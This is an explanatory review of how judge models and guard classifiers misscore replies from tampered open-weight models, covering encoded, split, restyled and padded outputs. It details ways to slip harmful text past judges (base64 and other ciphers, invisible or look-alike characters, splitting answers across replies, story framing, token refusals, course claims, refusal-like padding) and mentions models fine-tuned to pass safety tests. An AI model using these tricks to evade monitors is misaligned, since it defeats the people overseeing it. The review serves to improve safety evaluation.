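# Blind spots of model judges on obfuscated and unusual outputs from tampered open-weight models

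## How is a tampered model's output judged?

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually build safeguards into such a model by training it to refuse harmful requests or lack harmful knowledge. Users can undo these safeguards by changing the weights or the model's internal activations, which researchers call tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

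To test whether a safeguard survives tampering, researchers tamper with the model, send it harmful requests and measure how harmful its replies are. There can be many thousands of replies, so a second model, the judge, usually labels or scores them. The result therefore depends on the judge as well as the tampered model. The safeguard looks stronger than it is if the judge labels harmful replies safe, and weaker if it flags empty replies as harmful.

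A judge's accuracy is known only for the kinds of text it has been tested on, and tampered models can produce other kinds. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift. There is little direct evidence on how judges handle it after tampering. Most studies of judge error either attack untampered models through the prompt or examine filters that read prompts, so applying their results to tampered models requires inference.

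### From download to score

A researcher testing the safeguards of a chat model with eight billion parameters might first run the unaltered model on a set of harmful requests to get a baseline, then tamper with the model in one of several ways. Harmful fine-tuning continues the model's training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless text but can still erode refusals as a side effect. Removing the refusal direction deletes one component of the model's activations that refusing depends on. Perturbing activations shifts the model's internal states towards compliance while it processes a request, without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues also list pruning, merging with other models, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) as changes that can impair safety.

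The researcher then sends the tampered model the same requests. Many researchers use the 313 "forbidden prompts" from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024), which cover six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. The judge scores every reply, and the researcher compares the average score with the baseline.

One round of tampering and judging is rarely enough, because the damage depends on training settings such as the learning rate. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a toolkit that automates the whole process, and tried 40 settings for most attacks on each model. They reported the setting with the highest harmfulness score among those where the model lost at most a tenth of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The judge's scores therefore also determine which tampered model is reported, and this selection favors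 settings whose replies the judge wrongly scores as highly harmful.

Developers seldom publish tampering evaluations. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released foundation models in 2025, as of 15 October, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model family. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a tampering evaluation, published in a separate paper on adversarial fine-tuning. The documentation for the other nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3, did not mention one. Casper and colleagues note that these developers may have run tests without reporting them, but the public evidence on those models has to come from outsiders working after release.

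### Three kinds of judge

Some judges are classifiers fine-tuned only to decide whether a reply fulfils a harmful request. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on labels from GPT-4, then compared the resulting classifier with human judgments on a manually labelled set. This training is cheap, but the classifier can learn GPT-4's mistakes as well as its skill.

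Researchers often use a guard model as a judge. This is a classifier trained to flag unsafe prompts or replies in a running service, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are common choices. Their answers have a fixed format, so in *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) could take each verdict from the guard's scores for its "safe" and "unsafe" labels. A guard's training reflects a content policy, which may differ from a tampering test's criterion of whether the reply gives real help with the request.

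The remaining option is a general model with a grading rubric. StrongREJECT, the widely used score that Souly and colleagues introduced, works this way. A model such as GPT-4o-mini receives the request, the reply and scoring instructions, writes out its reasoning, and then gives three ratings: whether the reply refuses (0 or 1), how specific it is and how convincing it is (each from 1 to 5). After rescaling the last two to run from 0 to 1, the score is

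score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

In an invented example, the forbidden request is for a sourdough recipe. The tampered model's recipe gives quantities and an oven temperature but allows only four minutes for the dough to rise. The judge records no refusal, a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness. Rescaling turns the 4 into (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 and the 3 into 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.625. A refusal would score 0. A reply that promised to help but gave no recipe would also score 0, since two ratings of 1 rescale to zero. Souly and colleagues also offer a small judge that anyone can run locally, a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on about 15,000 replies that the rubric judge had scored.

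Researchers either average these scores or turn each into a yes or no and report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack counts as having produced harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, counted a reply as harmful if its score exceeded 0.5. Two sets of replies with the same average score can have very different success rates. Fifty replies scored 1 and fifty scored 0 average 0.5, as do a hundred replies scored 0.5, but with this cut-off the success rate is 50% for the first set and zero for the second.

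Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence, even in the worst case. That margin accounts for chance variation in which prompts were chosen. If a judge errs in the same direction on every garbled reply, it adds a separate error that more prompts will not reduce.

### Counting a judge's errors

Here are invented counts for 200 replies, of which 80 are truly harmful.

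| | Judge says harmful | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Truly harmless | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that the judge labels safe, here 20 of 80, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags as harmful, here 30 of 120, also 25%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful, here 60 of 90, or about 67%. The attack success rate is 45% by the judge's labels, close to the true rate of 40%, because the 20 false negatives offset most of the 30 false positives.

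Precision also depends on the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose a stronger safeguard leaves only 20 harmful replies among the 200 and the judge keeps the same two error rates. It flags 15 harmful replies and 45 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 25%. Precision measured on a badly compromised model is therefore a poor predictor of the same judge's precision on a model that mostly resisted tampering.

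To estimate these rates, researchers compare the judge's labels with human labels on a set of outputs called a validation set. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three annotators. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful replies, Llama Guard 3 missed 4%, the HarmBench classifier missed 12% and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50%. Because the sample had only 50 harmful replies, WildGuard's 2% is one reply and Llama Guard 3's 4% is two.

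Souly and colleagues used a larger set of 1,361 replies from four models and took the median of five labellers' ratings for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric judge differed from the humans by 0.077 on average, and by 0.196 on replies the humans had rated at least partly harmful. Together with the judge's average score on harmless replies, these figures imply that only about a quarter of the replies were harmful at all, and that the overall error is low largely because the rest were easy to judge. One of the four models was Dolphin, a version of the open-weight Mixtral that its makers had trained to remove its safety fine-tuning. The validation therefore included a tampered model, but one that often gave high-quality answers, which are easier to judge.

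High agreement on one set may not carry over to another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges' accuracy on the outputs of attacks often fell close to chance. Having people read every output would quickly become too expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their entire $2,500 budget on labels, at about $1.84 per reply. At that rate, labelling the 12,520 replies from 40 settings of one attack on one model, each run on all 313 prompts, would cost about $23,000. That estimate assumes hired labellers rather than specialists in chemistry or computer security.

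The problem is harder in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. The paper's 6,642 human labels cover only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. Nobody read the replies that the judge had called safe, because nearly all of them would have been refusals or irrelevant text. This was a sensible use of money and gives a good estimate of the judge's precision, but it can't give the judge's false negative rate, which matters most if tampering produces harmful text in a form that the judge overlooks.

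The other obstacle is that some replies are dangerous to share. A reply with working instructions for a weapon becomes more hazardous with each person who handles it, and nobody can responsibly publish it in a validation set. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing the replies would reveal nothing new. As a result, their validation provides little evidence about answers that only a specialist could assess, which may be the most concerning answers from a capable open-weight model.

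### Unusual outputs and the ways a judge can fail

Five forms of output deserve separate attention, because each tends to push a judge's errors in its own direction.

| Form of output | What the judge receives | Error it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Harmful content in a cipher, in look-alike letters or with invisible characters mixed in | False negative |
| Split up | Harmful content in pieces, each innocent when read alone | False negative |
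| Euphemistic or restyled | Harmful content in coded words or in another style, such as a story | Mostly false negative |
| Damaged | Garbled, repetitive or factually broken text | Mostly false positive, if the judge credits the attempt |
| Off-format | Text that continues the request instead of answering it, or carries stray template phrases | Either |

Crude fine-tuning may harm a model's general ability along with its safeguards, so the model can produce damaged or off-format text without anyone intending it. Encoded or split-up replies are more likely to come from a model that someone has trained or prompted to write that way. A test that uses only ordinary requests and ordinary fine-tuning may therefore never produce such replies, while a deliberate attacker might.

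A judge may label harmful obfuscated text "safe" because it cannot read the text, or because it understands the text but misapplies its rule. Both produce the same false negative. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by looking inside two guard models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the guard's internal activations, to distinguish harmful from benign prompts in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the activations that encoded prompts produced. If the probe still detected the harmful content when the guard's verdict was "safe", that content was represented in the guard's activations.

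More training on verdicts may help a guard that recovers the content and passes it anyway, but it will do nothing for one that never recovers the content, which needs something like a decoding step first. However, Zhang and colleagues tested prompts rather than the replies of tampered models. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the guard's verdict could have used it.

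A judge can also read a reply correctly and apply its rule correctly, yet give a misleading score because the rule measures the wrong thing. Usually, the rule rewards willingness to answer when it should measure whether the reply contains usable content. Souly and colleagues found that the crudest method, which counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, overrated replies by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own rubric judge overrated them by 0.01.

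Human labels don't necessarily solve this problem, because labellers also follow a scoring rule. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored intent and compliance, and could mark a reply as harmful even if its malicious code would not run or its instructions would fail in practice. A judge that agreed perfectly with those labels could still be a poor guide to whether a tampered model can do damage.

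## Can judges read harmful text that is encoded or split up?

Guard models can miss encoded text completely, at least in prompts. Two widely used guards that flag nearly every harmful request in plain English flagged none of the same requests in base64, a standard code that turns any data into letters, digits and symbols. Researchers have much less data on encoded replies, which a judge would have to read in a tampering test. Models can produce such replies. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that a fine-tuned GPT-4 produced harmful content on 99.4% of encoded prompts, in outputs that did not appear harmful until decoded.

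The best evidence on whether a judge fails to read such text, or reads it and still answers "safe", comes from prompts.

### Two guards and nineteen encodings

Zhang and colleagues tested two guard models, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion parameters) and WildGuard (seven billion). They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts, and 100 benign prompts matched to them by topic, and wrote all 200 in 19 encodings. Twelve were ciphers or number codes that replace every character, such as base64, hex and Morse. Two reordered the letters or words. The other five altered the underlying characters, for example by mixing in invisible ones or swapping in look-alike letters from another alphabet. A short line before each encoded prompt named the encoding but did not ask the guard to decode it.

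The table shows how many harmful prompts out of 100 each guard flagged. The plain-text row is calculated from each guard's flag rate on benign prompts and the reported gap between its harmful and benign flag rates.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Base32 | 0 | 0 |
| Hex | 0 | 0 |
| Nine other ciphers and number codes | 0 to 2 | 0 |
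| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Invisible characters mixed in | 83 | 71 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Combining marks | 79 | 25 |
| Unicode tag characters | 0 | 0 |

With 100 prompts per encoding, a guard that flags none could have a true flag rate of up to about 4%. Even so, the guards went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85 of the prompts written in full-width letters (the wide versions of Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting), while WildGuard flagged none. Replacing one guard with the other could therefore reverse a conclusion.

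WildGuard flagged 45 of the 100 benign prompts in plain text, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 23. Some of their apparent success on lightly disguised text may therefore come from a general tendency to flag text, harmful or not.

### Unread, or read and passed?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the guards had recovered the content by using the probe described earlier, which they had fitted on plain text. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For each encoding, they tried 64 places in the guard (two text positions at each of 32 layers) and kept the best result.

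A search that wide can easily find a signal unrelated to decoding. Four further checks eliminated most of the apparent evidence that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard understood the ciphers they let through. That evidence came from a conventional significance test, which compares the probe's score with its scores on shuffled labels. Of the 19 encodings, 17 passed this test for Llama Guard 3 and 12 passed for WildGuard.

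Prompt length was one confound, because the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74. Ranking the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 65.4%, and encoding doesn't remove the difference in length. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, Llama Guard 3 still separated harmful from benign prompts better than chance in 6 encodings, and WildGuard did so in 7.

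Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the guards could plausibly decode the prompts. A guard can only return verdicts, so they gave the encoded prompts to the general model underlying each guard and asked it to write out the original text. The model underlying Llama Guard 3 failed completely on 12 of the encodings, and the one underlying WildGuard failed completely on 14. Assuming the guards inherit this inability, any signal the probe finds on those encodings must come from surface features. The researchers therefore used the scores on those encodings to set a minimum for the others, and four encodings exceeded it for each guard.

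This check removed the study's most striking result. On one simple letter-shifting cipher, Llama Guard 3 had appeared to recover 77 of the 100 harmful prompts, according to the probe, while flagging none, but the underlying model could not decode that cipher at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high apparent decoding rate with a flag rate of exactly zero looks like the most publishable finding but is also the pattern a false positive produces with this method.

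The probe could also have been recognising individual prompts, because it had been fitted on all of them in plain text. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted it on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, across 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 98.5% to 84.5%, and Llama Guard 3 lost one more encoding.

In the last check, of the guards' verdicts, WildGuard flagged 44 of 100 benign plain-text prompts when they followed the line about combining marks, but only 25 of the harmful prompts that contained the marks. Its verdicts on that encoding were uninterpretable, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the encoding. Three encodings remained for each guard. One of them, reversed word order, leaves every word intact and served only as a control.

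For text with invisible characters, the probe indicated that Llama Guard 3 recovered the harmful content in about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts but still passed them as safe. For WildGuard the figure was about 7. Before the test on unseen prompts, the estimates were 17 and 23. The new estimates are uncertain, ranging across the random splits from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. Llama Guard 3 missed 17 of every 100 prompts in all and WildGuard missed 29, so the probe found the harmful content in roughly half of Llama Guard 3's misses and a quarter of WildGuard's. For look-alike letters, the estimates were 3 and 4 per 100, with ranges that include zero.

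The ciphers have not been measured. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the guards failed to decode base64, because a linear probe can miss content that a model represents in a more complicated way. Their results therefore distinguish the two causes only for lightly disguised text, and the cause is still unknown where the guards failed completely.

The guards seem not to flag text merely because it looks encoded. Using a generous threshold for what counted as decoded, Zhang and colleagues found that, across the surviving encodings, a guard flagged at most one prompt per 100 without decoding it. A stricter threshold combined with unseen prompts raised this to between 7 and 26 per 100, though that combination tends to overcount. The near-zero flag rates on ciphers are stronger evidence, because a guard that reacted to encoding itself would have flagged at least some of those prompts.

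These results all concern prompts, and WildGuard's reply field was empty throughout. In a tampering test, a judge would usually receive the harmful request in plain text beside an encoded reply. The visible request might lead it to flag the pair regardless of the reply, or it might equally find nothing harmful in the reply and answer "safe". A StrongREJECT judge that could not interpret a reply would probably record no refusal and give the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. The resulting score would be zero, the same as for a refusal. Rubric judges often run on larger models that may decode base64 unaided, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the two guards.

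### Decoding before judging

Researchers can convert the reply back into ordinary text before giving it to the judge. A short program can delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters. This helps whether the judge failed to read the text or read it and passed it, so researchers don't need to know the cause first.

A judge needs a decoder to read ciphers. Every encoding Zhang and colleagues used is exactly reversible, so decoding recovers the full text if the encoding is known. They describe an earlier system, DecipherGuard (2025), that decodes prompts before classifying them and fixes much of the failure in guard models.

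Encodings that nobody anticipated are the difficult ones. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built a normalising guard to stop tool-using agents from sending out a secret. It let through no attempts that used the encodings it was written for, but 33.3% of attempts across three others. One of those three always passed, and the other two produced no leaks. The guard was looking for one known string, which is easier than judging whether a passage is harmful, but its results still show why a decoder should be tested on encodings its author did not have in mind.

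A researcher testing a tampered model can read encoded text more easily than the operator of a live filter can. A researcher who designed the attack knows the encoding and can routinely decode the replies. A live filter also has to be fast, which limits what it can catch. Zhang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Fairoze and colleagues that starts from the impossibility result that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from benign ones. Someone judging stored replies can use a larger model and spend longer on each.

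This advantage shrinks when someone else has tampered with the model. The researcher can then try common decoders and check whether any of them produces readable text. Replies that remain unreadable should be counted separately, because counting them as safe assumes they are harmless. Some may need expert review.

Another option is to probe the activations of a model that understands the code. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect requests for help with biological harm. When they encoded users' messages with five unfamiliar ciphers, the probes' AUROC fell to between 57% and 67%, compared with 99.90% for their main probe on plain text. After the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model to handle each cipher, the same probes reached about 96% to 99% without retraining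 (the figure they highlight is 98.85%).

He and colleagues conclude that the original model could not interpret the ciphers, so its activations contained little that a probe could detect. Zhang and colleagues' warning about linear probes also applies here, since a failed probe doesn't prove that the content was absent. But the large gain after fine-tuning makes it more likely that the original model didn't understand the ciphers. Differences in length or layout can't explain the gain, because the encoded messages were the same before and after fine-tuning.

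This is encouraging for tests of open-weight models. A tampered model that writes useful text in a cipher must represent some of the text's meaning internally, and researchers who have the weights can examine those representations. A probe on that model might then flag a reply that no separate judge could read. He and colleagues did not test this directly, because they encoded the users' messages and not the model's replies. They also did not test attackers who train a model to evade the probe.

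A probe with an AUROC near 99% can also miss many harmful messages. In their plain-text biology tests, He and colleagues raised AUROC by less than one percentage point from 97.40%, yet the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by a relative 35.55%. They report only AUROC for the ciphers, so it is unknown how many harmful messages a probe would catch at a strict threshold.

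### When is encoded output usable?

An encoded reply does harm only if it contains something useful, and small untampered models often can't understand an encoded request. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, wrote each of 300 harmful requests in seven forms and sent them to five open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters. A judge sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. Comprehension failure means the reply showed that the model had misunderstood the request, for instance by answering a different one.

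The table shows five of the seven forms. Several also added emojis or a question frame, so the differences do not isolate the effect of the encoding.

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
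| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

The models gave 343 harmful replies to plain-text requests. When the same requests arrived in base64, none of the replies were harmful: 299 were comprehension failures, 34 were safe and 10 were indeterminate. A judge with only two labels, harmful and safe, would make base64 look like an excellent safeguard, but the four labels show that most of the improvement came from models failing to understand the requests.

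Mistral 7B is the clearest example of a model giving harmless replies because it misunderstood encoded requests. It complied with 91% of the plain-text requests but none of the base64 ones, 96.67% of which it misunderstood. Its replies often included a claim to have decoded the request, followed by unrelated text, such as the opening lines of *Hamlet* in reply to a request about ransomware. A judge would be right to call that reply harmless, but it isn't evidence of a safeguard. Gemma 2 9B did much better, responding safely to 83% of the base64 requests.

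Blank replies can mislead in the same way. Maddula also ran gpt-oss-20b, which returned nothing for any of the 300 base64 requests. A scoring rule that counted blanks as safe would have given it a perfect score on them. The generation settings caused the blanks. When Maddula re-ran 46 prompts from the affected part of the run without a length limit, all 46 produced text. He had already labelled empty replies indeterminate and kept this model out of the main results.

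Maddula's results suggest that just asking a small model to work in base64 usually ruins the answer. They are weaker evidence about tampered models. He encoded the requests but did not ask for encoded replies, and he ran the models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have worsened their comprehension. Larger or newer models may read base64 without trouble. Fine-tuning can also add an ability that the original model lacks, as the fine-tuned GPT-4 showed in 2024.

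The comprehension-failure label is sometimes wrong. The judge, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, saw the original request as well as the encoded one, which should have made its task easier. A human annotator, who did not see the judge's labels, agreed with 93 of 100 chosen at random. For the three hardest forms (digits for letters, base64 and a hybrid), the annotator agreed on only 15 of 25 replies that the judge had labelled safe or misunderstood. Across the whole audit, the annotator checked 29 comprehension-failure labels on those forms and confirmed 19. The annotator judged six of the other replies safe, two harmful and two indeterminate.

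A sample of 29 replies, two of them harmful, is too small for a reliable estimate. But the judge had labelled 2,048 replies on those three forms as comprehension failures and only 74 as harmful. If the same share of those 2,048 replies were harmful, the judge would have missed about 140 harmful replies, nearly twice as many as it found. Its stated confidence would not have helped identify these errors, because it was high for every reply in the audit, including those the judge got wrong.

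### Harm spread over several pieces

A judge can also miss harmful text in ordinary English if it sees only part of the reply. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies, cutting each reply to its first 512 tokens (roughly 380 English words) before scoring. Gao does not report how many replies were longer than that or whether the cut changed any verdicts.

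The risk depends on where the harmful content appears. If a long reply opens with background and warnings and gives instructions only later, the judge receives only the introduction and may correctly label it harmless. The exchanges on chemical and biological weapons that He and colleagues studied averaged about 3,000 tokens, counting both the user's and the model's text, so the first 512 tokens would cover about a sixth of an average exchange. Encoding can make this worse because encoded text often needs more tokens for the same content. If a cipher tripled the number of tokens, the first 512 would hold only about 125 words of the original text.

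Text can also be lost before it reaches the judge. To save computing time, Maddula told three of the five models to keep their replies to 75 words, and many replies from two of them were labelled from unfinished text. An attacker running the model at home would not set that limit, so a reply that seems to have too little detail to be useful in the test might have continued.

A judge may also miss a harmful answer that is split across several replies, even when it can read all of the text. Suppose again that the forbidden request is for a sourdough recipe, and that the tampered model gives it over four replies. One discusses flour and water, another how to keep a starter alive, and the last two cover shaping and baking. A StrongREJECT judge might give each reply a 2 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness, because each contains only part of the recipe. Each reply then scores (0.25 + 0.5)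 / 2 = 0.375, so with a cut-off of 0.5, none counts as a success. If the judge scored the four replies as one text, it might give them a 5 and a 4, for a score of 0.875.

Averaging the four scores and taking the highest both give 0.375, so neither helps. The judge has to read the pieces together. This is simple when they come from one conversation, because the researcher can submit the full transcript. However, a judge validated on single replies may be less accurate on long transcripts. It is much harder when the pieces come from separate conversations and nothing marks them as belonging together. A test that sends each request once and scores one reply never produces a split answer, so it provides no evidence about how a judge would handle one.

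He and colleagues offer indirect evidence that harmful content is often scattered. Their probe scores short windows of 16 tokens and averages the eight highest scores. They also tried training it to give more even scores across an exchange. This reduced false alarms when applied to harmless exchanges, but applying it to harmful ones as well made detection slightly worse in most of their comparisons. They suggest this is because harmful exchanges may have evidence in several separate places, such as an initial request and a later elaboration. This evidence concerns scattering within one exchange, where the probe had access to all the text up to the window it was scoring.

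None of these studies measured how often a judge misses harmful content that a model has split across replies, and none compared a judge's verdicts on full and shortened versions of the same replies. Rahman and Kim did not test secrets sent in pieces, but they expect a guard that checks one message at a time would probably fail. He et al. drew their biology data from attacks that included disguised outputs and content reassembled from fragments, but they report no separate result for either. The effect of truncation would be easy to measure. A researcher could take long replies that people have already labelled in full, run the same judge on the full and shortened versions, and count the verdicts that change.

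## Do euphemism, tone and style change a judge's verdict?

The phrasing of harmful text can also mislead a judge, even when the text is complete and in plain English. Rewriting harmful replies as stories tripled one judge's false negative rate. Putting a brief refusal in front of harmful replies changed about a fifth of another judge's correct verdicts to "safe". The same changes barely affected other judges. Euphemism is harder to deal with because it replaces the words that carry the harmful content, while a change of tone leaves most of them in place.

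### The same reply told as a story

Eiras and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model, Mistral Nemo, rewrite their 100 labelled replies in three styles: a bullet-point list, a formal news report and a story. They told it to change only the style and keep the information and keywords. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports.

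The table shows each judge's false negative rate on the 50 harmful replies.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Llama Guard 3's apparent improvement on stories comes from a single reply, and WildGuard's rise comes from five, which could be chance. If verdicts were equally likely to change in either direction, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more replies when they were written as stories, which is much harder to explain by chance.

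Overall accuracy can hide this kind of error. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% on stories, because it missed five more harmful replies but wrongly flagged three fewer harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma also flagged fewer harmless stories, so the style made all three judges more lenient. The same style made Llama Guard 3 stricter, raising its false positive rate from 12% to 18%.

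The human labels only recorded whether a reply was harmful, so they don't show that the stories were as useful as the originals. In the example Eiras and colleagues give, a general outline of how criminals infiltrate an agency becomes a florid tale about shadowy figures. A judge that scores specificity could reasonably rate the tale lower, even if both versions deserve the label "harmful".

Tampering may make such styles more common. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless examples in a single style, then sent it harmful requests asking for that style. The attack success rate rose by 28 percentage points for lists, 34 for news stories, 39 for poems and 57 for legal documents. Fine-tuning a model to write poetry could therefore weaken its safeguards most against harmful requests for poems, and few validation sets contain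 harmful poems. They used GPT-4o as the judge and did not measure how its error rate varied with style. If GPT-4o tends to miss harm in verse, the true rise for poems was larger than 39 points.

Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text to the replies without altering the harmful part. When they surrounded each reply with long passages resembling a refusal, WildGuard missed every harmful example, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies. Llama Guard 3's false negative rate rose from 4% to 28% and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 90%. The HarmBench classifier's rate stayed at 12% in this test but reached 94% in a separate one with a much longer passage after the reply.

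A person who tampers with a model for their own use has little reason to pad its answers like this. The result matters more if someone trains a model to pass safety tests, a threat that Eiras and colleagues discuss. It also matters more if tampering only partly removes a model's tendency to refuse, because the model might then apologise or lecture the user before answering anyway.

### Nine fixed additions

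Rewriting a reply can change its content slightly, so a judge that changes its verdict isn't always mistaken. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving every reply unchanged and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it.

The study used 600 replies from JailbreakBench, 300 harmful and 300 refusals, which came from prompt attacks on four untampered models. It tested nine additions to these replies. Six made harmful replies sound safer, for example with a disclaimer or a passage of ethical reflection, and three made refusals sound dangerous. Eight judges scored the results: a keyword matcher, two guard models, three chat models, and GPT-4o-mini with two grading prompts.

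For each judge and addition, Zhou and colleagues took the replies that the judge had originally labelled correctly and calculated the share whose verdict flipped when the addition was included. Verdicts can also flip at random, so they had most of the judges score the same unaltered replies three times and recorded how often the three verdicts disagreed. They also ran a paired test, which compares each reply's verdict with and without the addition. If an addition has no effect, about as many verdicts should flip from "harmful" to "safe" as from "safe" to "harmful".

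The table shows the two additions that most often caused harmful replies to pass as safe. One was a token refusal that then introduced the reply as hypothetical. The other claimed the material was for a university course.

| Judge | Flips after token refusal | Flips after course claim | Disagreement on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, StrongREJECT-style prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
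| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

When the token refusal was added, 58 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed from "harmful" to "safe" and only 2 changed the other way. These counts imply that its false negative rate rose from 3% to about 22%. When the course claim was added, 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed to "safe" and 1 changed to "harmful", which implies a rise from about 8% to 19%. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts changed more often when it judged the same output again than when anything was added, so all of its changes could be noise.

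OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model that reasons before it answers, was almost unaffected. None of the nine additions changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, a smaller share than changed between repeated runs.

A token refusal may affect a judge's verdict because real refusals often contain an apology, so an apology usually indicates that a reply is safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) gives this reason for testing added apologies on safety judges, and makes a similar argument about citations, which are common in safe answers to requests for misinformation.

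The largest effects came from additions that asserted something, such as a refusal or a purpose. Additions that only changed the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the general prompt and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Some additions improved detection. When a moralising paragraph followed the harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 that it had previously missed and still caught all those it had caught before.

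Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the judge would not have fixed these errors. When Zhou and colleagues used the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent, and 11.9% of its verdicts flipped in all three runs with the course claim.

Two annotators checked a sample of 145 items, including 100 flips, and confirmed that 90 of the flips were errors by the judge. The other ten were replies that the dataset had labelled as refusals but that contained usable harmful content. One annotator was an author of the study, and the other saw only 40 of the items.

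GPT-4o-mini flipped its verdict after the token refusal more often on replies from the two open-weight models (39% for Vicuna 13B and 26% for Llama 2 7B) than on replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (8% each). Harm may be easier to overlook in a weaker model's prose, or the gap may come from differences in the topics or attacks behind each model's replies, which the study did not separate. Llama Guard 4's flip rate after the course claim was similar for all four models, between 10% and 15%. The higher rates for open-weight models with GPT-4o-mini are a reason to test tampered ones, but none of the four models in the study had been tampered with.

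The effect also varied by topic. The token refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of the 17 on malware and hacking. The course claim also flipped none of Llama Guard 4's 15 verdicts on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an added sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. With no flips in 17 replies, GPT-4o-mini's true rate on malware and hacking could still be as high as about 16%, so the result offers only limited reassurance about tests of technical harm.

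### Are judges fragile, or do some have faults that can be fixed?

The clearest evidence that a fault can be fixed comes from GPT-4o-mini, which scored the same replies with two different grading prompts. The StrongREJECT-style prompt reduced flips after the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%.

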